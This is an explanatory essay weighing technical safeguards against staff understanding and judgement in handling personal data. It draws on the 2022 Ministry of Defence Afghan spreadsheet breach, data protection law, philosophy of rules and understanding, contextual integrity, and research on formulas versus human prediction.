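# Technical safeguards and human judgement in organisations that handle personal data

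## The two positions and a data breach that both explain

Organisations that hold personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, can prevent its harmful use in two broad ways. They can build systems that stop a harmful use or limit its effects, such as access permissions or software that blocks certain files from being sent. They can also rely on staff who understand what the data is, whom it could hurt and when a use of it would be wrong. Nearly all organisations do both. How far systems can replace staff judgement is an old question in security engineering and data protection, and AI products that read and act on people's files and messages have raised it again.

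Supporters of the safeguards-first position argue that people will always make errors, so an organisation should put its effort into systems that make those errors harmless. Supporters of the understanding-first position argue that a system protects only against harms that somebody foresaw, so an organisation whose people do not understand their data will eventually build the wrong system or none at all. Both sides can point to a 2022 data breach at the UK Ministry of Defence.

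### The email of February 2022

In April 2021 the ministry opened the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP), a scheme to resettle Afghans who had worked for or with the British government. After the Taliban took Kabul that August, British officials could no longer ask Afghan ministries to confirm applicants' identities, so they had to find other people who could vouch for the applicants.

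On 22 February 2022 an official emailed a spreadsheet of applicants to a trusted contact outside the ministry. The public spending watchdog set out the facts in the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025): the file ran to 33,345 lines and held the names and contact details of about 18,700 applicants to ARAP and an earlier scheme, in some cases with information about their relatives. The official thought it was a much smaller set. On its face the file covered around 150 people, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. (Parliament's Defence Committee counts "more than 18,500 applications"; the ministry's own total has moved a little as staff cleaned the data.)

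The rest of the data was in the file but hidden from view. Spreadsheet software lets a user hide rows, columns or a whole sheet, also called a tab. The hidden cells stay in the file when it is emailed, and the recipient can reveal them with a click or two. Filtering has a similar effect. A user who filters for applicants from one unit sees only those rows, but the others are still in the file. People hide data for good reasons, mostly to make a big table readable, but a colleague who later opens the file sees a short list and may not realise there is more. Even copying the list into a new file can carry hidden rows along unless the user chooses to copy visible cells only. Accounts differ on which feature was involved in this breach, though the result would have been the same. Arab News' *'Chaotic' UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak* reports hidden rows, while the BBC's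 *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* reports a hidden tab.

The risk of sharing hidden data in spreadsheets was well known. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, had published guidance on it since at least 2015, and from June 2021 central government required staff to check for hidden tabs, columns and rows before sharing a file. The ministry also had local guidance on this. These details come from the Defence Committee's inquiry as summarised in AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a guide for Afghans seeking relocation. The committee also found that the sender did not know the extra data was there, and apparently did not know that a spreadsheet could contain hidden data.

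Nobody at the ministry noticed for eighteen months, until personal details of ten people from the file appeared on Facebook on 14 August 2023. The ministry told the ICO and the police, and the police saw no need for a criminal investigation. It also asked the High Court for an injunction because it feared that publicity would lead the Taliban to the list. The court granted a super-injunction, which forbids people to disclose even that the injunction exists, and it stayed in force until 15 July 2025. During that time the government opened a secret resettlement route for people whom the leak had put at the highest risk. As of July 2025 the ministry estimated that 7,355 people were eligible through that route as a direct result of the breach, at a cost of around £850 million. AfghanEvac notes that the auditors could not confirm the cost because the ministry had not recorded it separately. Government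 officials called the message probably "the most expensive email ever sent", according to the regulator's documents that the BBC reported.

How much harm the leak itself did is still disputed. Paul Rimmer, a retired senior civil servant whom the ministry asked to review the matter in 2025, thought it unlikely that the Taliban would target someone merely for being on the list. The Defence Committee heard a good deal of evidence to the contrary and declined to treat his review as final. The cost also depended heavily on the choices ministers made about numbers, housing and pace while the injunction was in force. The £850 million therefore reflects both the leak and the response, and would be a poor guide to the value of a better spreadsheet policy.

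### Conflicting accounts of the cause

Sir Ben Wallace was Defence Secretary when the email went out in February 2022. In September 2021, staff on the same scheme had exposed 245 applicants' email addresses to one another by putting them in a visible address field instead of the blind-copy field. Wallace says he then instructed that two people must check any data before it left the department. Giving evidence in January 2026, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2026), he blamed a person rather than the procedure. He said the check "clearly did not happen", or that the checkers had failed at it, and that "someone definitely did not do their job".

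The ministry wrote in its evidence that the breach took place "while officials were following agreed processes". The two statements can hardly both be right, and Lincoln Jopp, a member of the House of Commons Defence Committee, said so when it questioned a minister and two senior ministry figures in May 2026. Dominic Wilson, one of the two senior figures, explained that the phrase meant only that sending details outside the department was established practice at the time. He added that a second checker would have made no difference, because the data was buried and nobody would have looked for it. Jopp answered that this depended on how competent the checker was and what they were looking for. Wilson had not been there in 2022 and did not know whether anyone had made the second check.

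Jopp has the stronger argument here. Government guidance already told staff to look for hidden tabs. A checker who understood that guidance would have unhidden everything, or wondered why a list of 150 names made such a large file, but one who didn't would have seen the same tidy list as the sender and approved it. A second signature adds very little if both people hold the same false belief about spreadsheets. But Wallace's account is not proved either. No public evidence shows that anyone skipped the check, and Wilson may be right that the people available to do it would have missed the data.

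David Williams, then the ministry's top civil servant, took a position between the two. In an October 2025 letter, excerpted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025), he called the incident a "one-off action" that did not reflect a wider culture of non-compliance, but conceded that the lack of proper systems had made the error easier. The regulator reached a similar view and imposed no fine. The ICO's *Explaining our approach to the MoD data breach* (2025) gives reasons that include the urgency of the operation, the public money already spent on repair, and the fact that it had made the same point by fining the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 after that force also released a spreadsheet with hidden personal data. The regulator had also fined the ministry £350,000 over the 2021 address-field error.

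The regulator's view deserves less weight than usual. In the ICO's *2022 Ministry of Defence Data Breach* (2025), a set of letters to Parliament and government, the Information Commissioner accepted that secrecy had kept his office from taking its usual approach. A few staff with security clearance received oral briefings and steered the ministry's own investigation. One employee wrote in a private email, quoted by the BBC, that the office had been "reliant on the MoD to gather evidence".

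In *Shifting heaven and earth* (2026), published in July, the House of Commons Defence Committee rejected the view that the breach was a one-off. It called the breach "not simply an individual mistake, but a foreseeable systemic failure", in a passage reproduced in EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*. The committee blamed a combination of inappropriate tools, weak procedures, insufficient training, poor continuity and an inadequate culture. The ministry itself had described high staff turnover and little corporate memory on the team. The trade publication IDM's *Afghan Data Breach Report Exposes Systemic Failures* (2026) highlights a further finding that the people who designed the casework arrangements did not sufficiently understand the risks they were creating.

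The unit's record does support the committee. The National Audit Office reports 49 data breaches there between 2021 and 2025. They were not all of the same kind, and the ministry judged only seven serious enough to report to the regulator. The number is evidence of generally poor handling, but it does not show that this particular error was bound to happen. Anyone deciding what to fix first also needs to know which causes mattered most, and the committee names five without ranking them. It is therefore unclear whether better tools would have been enough without changes to training and culture.

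### Safeguards, procedures and kinds of error

Some of the confusion in the hearings came from conflating four things. A *technical safeguard* is a feature of a system that prevents, limits or detects a harmful use of data without relying on a person to make the right choice each time, such as a block on exporting a database's full contents. A *process control* is a fixed procedure that people must follow, such as a checklist, a privacy review before a launch, or Wallace's two-person check. *Judgement* is deciding what to do in a particular case when no rule settles it, including whether a rule fits the case. *Understanding* is knowing why something is so well enough to draw the right conclusions in new cases. An official who has memorised "check for hidden tabs" can follow that rule, but one who understands that a file may hold more than the screen shows will also be wary of tracked changes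 in a document, or of a cropped photograph that still contains the full picture.

A tool can be technical without being a technical safeguard in this sense. Microsoft Excel has for many years included a Document Inspector that finds hidden rows and sheets and offers to remove them. But someone has to run it, and the people who need it most are unlikely to do so because they don't know about hidden rows.

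In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason classified errors by whether people did what they meant to do. A *slip* is a right intention carried out wrongly, such as typing the addresses into the wrong field. A *mistake* is an action carried out as intended but based on a wrong belief or a bad plan. Reason treated *violations* separately, as deliberate departures from a rule, usually by people who mean no harm and find that the rule slows them down.

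The September 2021 email looks like a slip, since people who know what the blind-copy field is for still fail to use it. The February 2022 email was a mistake, because the official sent the intended file to the intended person but was wrong about what the file contained. If somebody also knew of the two-person rule and ignored it, there was a violation as well. Wallace was in effect describing a violation and the ministry a mistake, and both descriptions could be true of the same email.

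The type of error matters because each type needs a different remedy. Telling people to take more care would have done little in February 2022, because a more careful official would only have rechecked the 150 visible rows. A better-designed form prevents more slips than knowledge does, since experts make slips too. Knowledge can prevent mistakes, and so can a design that shows people the facts, such as a warning before sending that the attachment contains 18,000 hidden rows. With violations, it usually helps to ask why people thought the rule was worth breaking, and then to make it easier to follow or impossible to skip. Reason also argued that front-line errors often result from conditions that managers and designers created long before. The committee's finding of a "foreseeable systemic failure" is of this kind.

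### The case for safeguards first

The ministry began using a proper system, the Defence Afghan Caseworking System, in May 2022, three months after the email. It controls who can view each record and logs access. Paul Lincoln, formerly the ministry's second most senior civil servant, told the House of Commons Defence Committee in April 2026 that the system would probably have prevented the breach. A month later the defence minister Luke Pollard said the ministry's new systems would make it impossible to send out entire datasets.

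When the official pressed send, public guidance had existed for seven years and a government-wide requirement for eight months, with local guidance on top of it. By Wallace's account, the Secretary of State had also given a direct instruction, prompted by an embarrassing failure on the same scheme. All of these safeguards relied on a particular person remembering them, understanding them and having time to apply them on the day, and they all failed at once. The only measure that did not depend on anyone's memory was still being built.

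The strongest case for putting safeguards first rests on the number of emails a large organisation sends. Even if staff are capable and careful, a very small error rate will produce a steady supply of errors. Computers also let one error affect far more people, since a clerk with a paper file could not have exposed the data of 18,700 people at once. Each employee has to learn the risks separately, and that understanding is lost when they leave, as people on this team often did. A few good designers, working without time pressure, can build a safeguard that protects even the newest recruit at the end of a bad week. An auditor can also test a safeguard in advance, but nobody can test whether 200 caseworkers will think of hidden rows at the right moment.

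Lincoln's "probably" is fair, but it is the opinion of a former official of the department, and nobody has tested the new system against the events of February 2022. The team also reported eighteen further personal data incidents between the breach and the end of November 2023, and the new system was running for most of that time. Wallace pointed out that figures like these may include errors that the controls caught before any data escaped. The new system probably prevented errors involving the bulk spreadsheet but left many other kinds possible. Since 2023 the ministry has added tools that label sensitive data and rules that block certain emails, which suggests it reached the same conclusion.

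### The case for understanding first

Someone had to commission the casework system, and Williams told the committee how that happened. The scheme began in the ministry's operational headquarters, on spreadsheets kept on a shared site. In the autumn of 2021 Williams moved it to a new directorate in head office. The civil servant who took charge there warned early on about data protection and information security and wanted the work off spreadsheets as quickly as possible, which led to the development of the new system. So at least one person had seen the danger some months before the breach and told the head of the department. EIN reported that the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, went further and found that the ministry knew its systems were inadequate when it set the scheme up in 2021.

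The department never decided to treat the danger as urgent. Williams described it as lurching from crisis to crisis. Planners had expected to bring over about 800 principal applicants, or 4,000 people including their families. By early 2022 there were more than 100,000 applications, and Parliament and the press were asking about the backlog rather than about spreadsheets. Officials considered using the Home Office's immigration systems but dropped the idea because an upgrade there would have caused delay. Williams said that, with hindsight, the department should probably have closed the scheme in September 2021, set it up properly and reopened it.

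That would have been a hard choice, because people who had worked with British forces were in hiding, and a pause would have kept them there longer to lower a risk that had not yet shown itself. No software could have weighed one against the other, or alerted the ministry that its data had changed in character as it grew. Williams accepted that individually harmless pieces of information can become sensitive when combined, and that this had happened here. The Defence Committee was less willing to accept growth as an excuse. It said the tools were not fit for a "life-endangering dataset at any scale", as quoted in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (Markson, 2026). If that is right, someone who properly understood the data would have objected on the first day, when there were only a few hundred names.

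The official's intended disclosure also called for judgement. The regulator accepted that sharing the intended list was necessary to protect lives, because outsiders had to confirm who the applicants were. A system that blocked every outgoing list would have prevented the leak, but it would also have prevented the vetting. Somebody has to decide which outsider to trust, how many names to share and which details to include about each person, and a system can then enforce those decisions well.

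In its strongest form, the understanding-first position is that safeguards work, but an organisation's understanding limits how good they can be. People who do not see a danger will not pay for protection against it, and will not notice when the protection no longer suits the work. They may also switch it off because they see only the inconvenience.

The two positions are closer than they sounded in the hearings. Both can accept that the casework system would probably have blocked the email, and that somebody first had to see the need for such a system. They disagree about who needs that understanding. Safeguards-first is broadly right if a few designers and managers can do the thinking in advance for everyone else, since most staff then need only work within the system. But if new situations keep reaching front-line staff faster than designers can foresee them, many more people need to understand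 what they are handling. The Afghan case partly supports each side. A few people understood the need well enough to order the right system, but it did not reach the official's desk until May, so in February the official had only their own knowledge to rely on.

### What the law requires

Article 32 of the UK GDPR, the British version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, requires organisations to adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep personal data secure. Technical measures include encryption, access permissions and pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. Organisational measures are arrangements among people, such as policies, training, supervision and assigned responsibilities, and they include most process controls. The article does not rank the two kinds of measure or specify when one may make up for a lack of the other,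 so the law favours neither position.

The duty depends mostly on the meaning of "appropriate". An organisation must fit its measures to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, the purposes for which it uses the data, and how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. It must also test regularly whether the measures work. There is no formula for these decisions. The organisation makes the assessment first, and a regulator may disagree afterwards.

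In February 2022 the ministry had many more organisational measures than technical ones. The National Audit Office records the regulator's view that the ministry had policies and processes designed to address the risks, but it also records that the ministry's systems were not set up for the kind of sharing it was doing. This may explain why the regulator and the Defence Committee reached such different verdicts on the same facts. The regulator concluded that the breach did not come from a lack of policies or from systemic non-compliance with them. The committee asked whether such policies, which relied on spreadsheets, could ever have been enough for data that might get people killed. The committee's question fits the wording of Article 32 better, because a measure that exists on paper but does not suit the risk is not an appropriate one.

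### Counting human causes

Breach statistics seem at first to favour one side. About three-quarters of the personal data breaches reported to the ICO in early 2025 were in its "non-cyber" category, which includes emails sent to the wrong recipient and lost paperwork. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, publishes a widely cited yearly study of breaches around the world. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), the latest study found that people contributed to 62% of breaches. The security company Mimecast (2026) reports the same figure, up from 60% the year before, in 2025 data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches.

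These figures measure different things. The ICO counts what organisations report, and they can report only what they notice, so the Afghan file would have been missing from any such count for eighteen months. The human element in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) includes phishing, other forms of trickery and stolen credentials, so many of its cases involve an attacker deceiving somebody rather than an employee being careless. Verizon also records how each breach began, and its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% started with the exploitation of a software flaw, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's nineteen years.

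The remedy for a breach need not be of the same kind as its cause. Companies that sell training often conclude that if people cause most breaches, the remedy is to improve the people. But when somebody at the ministry put 245 addresses in the wrong field, a mailing tool that sends each applicant a separate message would have prevented the breach without anyone being more careful. Similarly, a software flaw is a technical cause, but the repair often has to wait until a manager decides that the system can go offline for an evening while engineers work on it.

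Headline percentages also don't account for base rates. People are involved in nearly everything an organisation does with data, so they will be involved in most of its failures, as well as most of the occasions when nothing goes wrong. Counting the failures that involve people is therefore little help in judging whether they are the weak part. To choose a remedy, an organisation would want to know how many of the breaches a given measure would have stopped, what it would have cost, and how much legitimate work it would have blocked. Headline percentages don't include this information, though trials of particular measures, such as staff training, sometimes do.

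Williams told the committee of an observation by Neil McIvor, the data protection expert who reviewed the ministry's practices after the leak. In McIvor's experience, most breaches come from well-meaning people who lack awareness, are under pressure, or work in a system without adequate controls. A statistician would record all three as human error. The official who sent the Afghan spreadsheet fitted all three descriptions, and if the ministry had fixed any one of these problems by February 2022, the list might have had only 150 names.

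## Why rules need judgement, and why judgement errs

Organisations usually respond to a data breach by adding rules or making the old ones more detailed. Philosophers have long argued that adding rules can never be enough, because somebody still has to decide which rule fits each case. This is the main argument for having staff who understand their data. But psychologists have seventy years of evidence that people make many such decisions badly and that a simple formula often does better, which is the main support for systems that don't depend on staff.

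### The regress of rules

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant set out the argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), at the start of *The Analytic of Principles* (A133/B172). He used "judgement" for the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule, and asked whether further rules could replace that ability.

A hospital might forbid staff to send sensitive data to its outside caterers. A ward clerk who wants to forward the patients' meal choices then has to decide whether those are sensitive. The hospital could add a rule that data is sensitive if it reveals somebody's health or religion, but the clerk would then have to decide whether "vegetarian, no onions" reveals a religion. Many Jains avoid onions, and so do many people who just dislike them. A third rule could list the diets that count, but the clerk would still have to decide whether a handwritten note on a menu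 card describes one of them.

Every added rule uses general terms, so it has no effect until somebody recognises that a case falls under them. If that recognition always required another rule, the series would never end and nobody could apply any rule. People do apply rules, so at some point they must see that a rule fits without consulting another.

Kant noticed that a doctor, a judge or a ruler can know many good rules, and even teach them well, and still misapply them. Such people may lack natural talent or enough practice with real cases. Kant thought judgement "can be practised only, and cannot be taught", but he is more hopeful in the rest of the passage, where he says that examples sharpen it. However, examples seldom match a rule exactly, and people who rely on them start to treat rules as formulas and stop thinking about the principle. Staff who learn about fraudulent emails only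 from last year's examples have much the same problem.

Even rules applied by software depend on human judgement. A mail filter that blocks any attachment with more than 100 rows can apply its rule thousands of times a day without judgement because its designers replaced a question that needs judgement (is this a bulk disclosure of personal data?) with one that a machine can settle by counting. The regress stops at the row count, but somebody had to judge that the row count was a good enough substitute. The filter will keep counting rows even when that is no longer true, for instance when staff start sending the same lists as photographs.

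Ludwig Wittgenstein took this problem further in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write out a series by adding two each time. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, sincerely believing that this continues the series in the same way. Pointing to the earlier numbers won't help, because they fit both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four after that". Any explanation of "the same way" can also be misread. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule cannot always involve interpreting it. In the end, people follow rules as they were trained to and as others in the same practice do.

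The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that the example raises a much more radical doubt about whether anyone ever follows a definite rule. Few commentators accept the solution he attributed to Wittgenstein. An organisation doesn't need to settle that dispute, but the milder point about custom matters to it, because new recruits learn what "share only what is necessary" means largely by watching colleagues. A team with high turnover, like the one behind the Afghan breach, can lose its shared sense of how to apply the rules even if the written rules stay the same.

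### Open texture

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, explained that cases keep arising that a rule's writers never settled because general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In a lecture published in 1958 and excerpted on Harvard's *Legal Theory* page, he gave the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. He said that the rule plainly forbids a car but that nobody can be sure about bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

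Hart developed this idea, which he called *open texture*, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Guidance on interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but never remove it because, as Kant argued, the guidance also uses general terms that need interpreting. Hart added to Kant's argument that even a perfectly precise language would leave gaps, because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The park's rule-makers wanted peace and quiet but never considered an electric toy car, so whoever deals with the first one has to decide whether a little quiet matters more than a child's fun.

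A hospital that banned sending patient records to "third parties" in 2005 had probably not considered that a doctor might paste a letter into an online translation tool so that a patient could read it. A better definition of "third party" would have helped only if the hospital had already weighed the patient's need to read the letter against the risk of giving it to the tool's operator.

A rule-maker can fix the meaning of a rule's words and apply them whatever happens. Hart called this formalism. It gives certainty, but it settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Software that enforces a fixed definition is formalist in this sense, which is often fine. Hart thought fixed rules work well where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs the rest, as killing does, or where people need a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. "Never put passwords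 in an email" is a good rule for the first reason.

In some areas the law uses what Hart called a variable standard, such as the duty to take reasonable care. People have to weigh the risks and burdens for themselves, and a court may correct them afterwards. The duty in Article 32 of the UK GDPR to take "appropriate" measures is a standard of this kind, so the law requires judgement even from an organisation that would like to run entirely on rules.

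Lon Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, thought Hart had conceded too little. He argued that nobody can apply even the core of a rule without knowing what the rule is for. In his example, some patriots want to mount a military truck, in working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. The same problem arises in a hospital with a rule that no patient data may leave the building. The rule plainly covers telling an ambulance crew about an unconscious patient's allergies, and a nurse who obeyed it could kill the patient.

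Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sees the deeper disagreement as one about formality, or how far officials should stick to the words of a rule when doing so wouldn't serve its purpose. Legal systems can differ on this, and so can employers. It may be sensible to hold staff to the letter of a rule that sometimes gives a silly result, if staff who are free to depart from it would produce worse results more often. Fuller's example shows that a literal rule will sometimes be wrong, but evidence is needed to establish whether people would do better.

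### Knowing a rule and understanding it

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave another reason why written rules fall short: people know more than they can tell. Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of a cyclist, who keeps upright by steering into each wobble along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride. An experienced records clerk may be using such *tacit knowledge* when a caller who claims to be a patient's brother sounds wrong, though the clerk could not say why.

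The clerk may also be reacting to the caller's accent. A feeling that nobody can explain is hard to check, so tacit knowledge and prejudice can be hard for others to tell apart. It is also hard to automate a task when people cannot put into words how they do it, an obstacle the economist David Autor named "Polanyi's paradox". He pointed out in 2014 that machine learning offers a way round it, because the software infers patterns from examples and nobody has to state them.

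Some of the knowledge that staff lack can be stated explicitly, but they may still not see what it implies. Suppose an employee knows that names must be removed from patient records before researchers see them. The employee deletes the names but leaves the full postcodes and dates of birth, which would let a neighbour identify most of the patients. The employee has followed the rule without understanding its purpose.

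In *Understanding Why* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. A trustworthy colleague can give you knowledge just by telling you something, but being told does not give you these abilities. Training that consists of announcing rules and testing whether people remember them is therefore unlikely to produce understanding.

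Stephen Grimm, of Fordham University, stays closer to the ordinary idea of knowledge and treats understanding as knowledge of causes. For Grimm, a person has to grasp how one thing depends on another, and so be able to say what would happen if something changed, rather than just accept a true sentence. The employee who deleted the names could not have said what would happen if a researcher compared the dates of birth with a local newspaper's birthday notices. Catherine Elgin, of Harvard, argues in *True Enough* (2017) that people mainly understand whole subjects rather than single facts, and that a useful simplification can be part of understanding even if it is false. For example, most files will not leak, but someone who thinks of every file as if it will leak will handle data well.

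These philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but all three accounts have similar practical implications. Understanding takes practice in drawing conclusions, it comes in degrees, and a person can have it for spreadsheets but not for photographs. This doesn't determine how many employees need it. Somebody who understood re-identification could have built an export tool that also removed postcodes and birth dates, and then the employee's ignorance would have done no harm.

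### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had a different, moral objection to handing certain decisions to computers. He believed that even if a computer could reach acceptable verdicts, there are some it ought not to give. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought the question itself obscene. He subtitled his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculation works out an answer by fixed steps from what the machine has been given, while judgement, for Weizenbaum, draws on a human life, including things that people learn only by being treated as human beings by others.

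In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement. *Reckoning* is the processing of representations, which computers do superbly. *Judgement* is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for the result. A reckoning system can label a file "low risk", but it has nothing at stake if the people in the file come to harm. Smith thought that no AI system of the time had judgement, and left open whether one ever could.

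Smith's standard is demanding, and many people fail to meet it at work. An official who ticks "checked for personal data" to clear a queue is reckoning too. Nor does the distinction show that reckoning gives worse results. It gives a reason to want a responsible person behind a decision about other people's data, but a machine could still make nearly all the individual decisions. The regress argument concerns whether rules can apply themselves, whereas Weizenbaum and Smith ask who may decide and who answers for the decision. An organisation could answer the regress argument by having one good designer and still fail Weizenbaum's test, if a machine should never have made the decision.

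### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, of Cornell Tech, has given the most influential account of what good judgement about personal data should assess. *Privacy in Context* (2010) sets out this account, called *contextual integrity*, which holds that privacy consists in information flowing in line with the legitimate norms of its social setting. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, since much sharing is proper, and from control, since a person's consent is only one of many conditions that can make a flow proper. For example, tax offices require people to reveal their earnings, and few think this violates privacy.

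Nissenbaum (2019) explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that a norm about information has five parameters: the *sender*, the *recipient*, the *subject* (the person the information is about), the *information type* and the *transmission principle*. The transmission principle is the condition on which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent, for money or under a judge's warrant. A description of a disclosure that leaves out a parameter is incomplete, and different people will fill the gap differently.

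A family doctor might write to a psychiatrist about a patient's depression. The doctor is the sender, the psychiatrist who is about to treat the patient is the recipient, and the patient is the subject. The information type is a diagnosis, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. Nobody would object to this disclosure. If the doctor sent the same letter, again in confidence, to the patient's employer, only the recipient would change, but the disclosure would be a serious wrong. A safeguard that checked only the wording, the encryption and the doctor's right to open the record would let the letter through, because all three could be the same as before.

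Nissenbaum gives three grounds for assessing a flow of information: the interests of the people it affects, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. The third ground is the distinctive one. If patients fear that employers will hear about their illnesses, they may lie to their doctors or stay away, and medicine then works less well for everybody. The purposes of medicine can also count against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

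The Afghan file fits the scheme. The sender, the recipient and the terms were all as intended, but the file wrongly included thousands of extra subjects.

Both sides of the argument about safeguards can use the theory. A designer can write its five parameters into software, and Nissenbaum welcomes formal languages that express the norms so that machines can enforce them. Researchers have also used the parameters to test AI models. In a hospital, where roles and kinds of information are fairly stable, an access system can capture much of what the norms require.

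It will capture less where the norms are unsettled. Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established norms, on the ground that they probably reflect a compromise between many interests, but admits that critics may see only the preferences of the powerful. Somebody has to decide when the presumption should be set aside. Some data also has no obvious type. GPS coordinates do not look like health information, but they can show weekly visits to a cancer clinic. The five parameters describe how information moves, but not what the recipient does with it. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, partly because American privacy rules often refer to it, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. One company may buy another and put its data to a new use, even where the law would have restricted an ordinary transfer between them.

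### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which examined how well people judge individual cases. Meehl compared two ways of using the same information about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would do well. Either a clinician considered the information and reached a conclusion, or a formula was used to calculate a prediction. In some twenty studies, the clinicians almost never did better than the formulas.

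In the earliest of them, a crude formula predicted at least as well as the experts. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells how the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess took 21 factors, such as age and whether the man had held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added up the scores. Two prison psychiatrists had assessed a thousand similar cases. When they predicted that a man would keep to parole, one psychiatrist was right about 85% of the time and the other about 80%, compared with about 86% for Burgess's sum. When they predicted a violation, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the sum 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the sum gave a prediction for every man.

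Later reviews found the same pattern on a much larger scale. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's summary, the formula was clearly better in 46% of the comparisons, the two were close in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in about 6%. In a 2006 review led by Stefanía Ægisdóttir, 52% favoured statistics and 10% favoured clinicians. So the formula is usually modestly better than the clinician or about as good, and it costs less. Extra information does not obviously help clinicians either, since a 1966 review by Jack Sawyer covered studies in which they had interviews that the formula lacked, and found no advantage for them.

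Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score forecasts. Among people who look identical in the recorded data, the outcome occurs for some share *q*, and a forecaster gives each of them the same probability *p*. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so the group's average error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, and if the future resembles the past, a table of past rates will come close to it. A clinician who has the same data and departs from the table can only do worse on average.

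Suppose a records office receives 100 requests that look the same on paper, of which 90 are genuine and 10 fraudulent. If the office counts correct decisions, its best rule is to approve them all and be right 90 times. If it instead treats a release to a fraudster as twenty times as bad as a needless refusal, approving everything does 200 units of harm (10 × 20) and refusing everything does 90, so the best rule is to refuse them all. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of measure fixes the best decision. The office must use judgement to decide how much worse a release to a fraudster is, because records of past requests cannot settle it.

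Meehl never proposed abolishing clinicians. The comparison applies when a question has a few possible answers, the data are in a form that a formula can use, and the future resembles the past. Recht adds that formulas become outdated as populations change, often faster than anyone updates them, and that people who defer to them all day may lose their own expertise. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout favour formulas more strongly. They argue that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve", though they grant that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

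### The broken leg

Meehl described a well-known exception to relying on formulas. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. This example is the strongest reason for letting people override formulas. As with Hart's toy car, the designers left out a fact that changes the answer.

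People too readily see a case as an exception to the rule. Meehl proposed keeping a record of how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and ignoring them if that record is worse than the actuarial table's.

Economists have since done this for bail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who decide which defendants to release before trial. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation, which they may override. By law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. Because some judges release more people than others, the study compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from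 similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could do this because cases are assigned to judges more or less at random.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

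The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have made better use of information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Some people can therefore spot decisive facts that an algorithm lacks, but an employer cannot identify these people by their seniority or confidence, and may not be able to identify them at all without outcome data.

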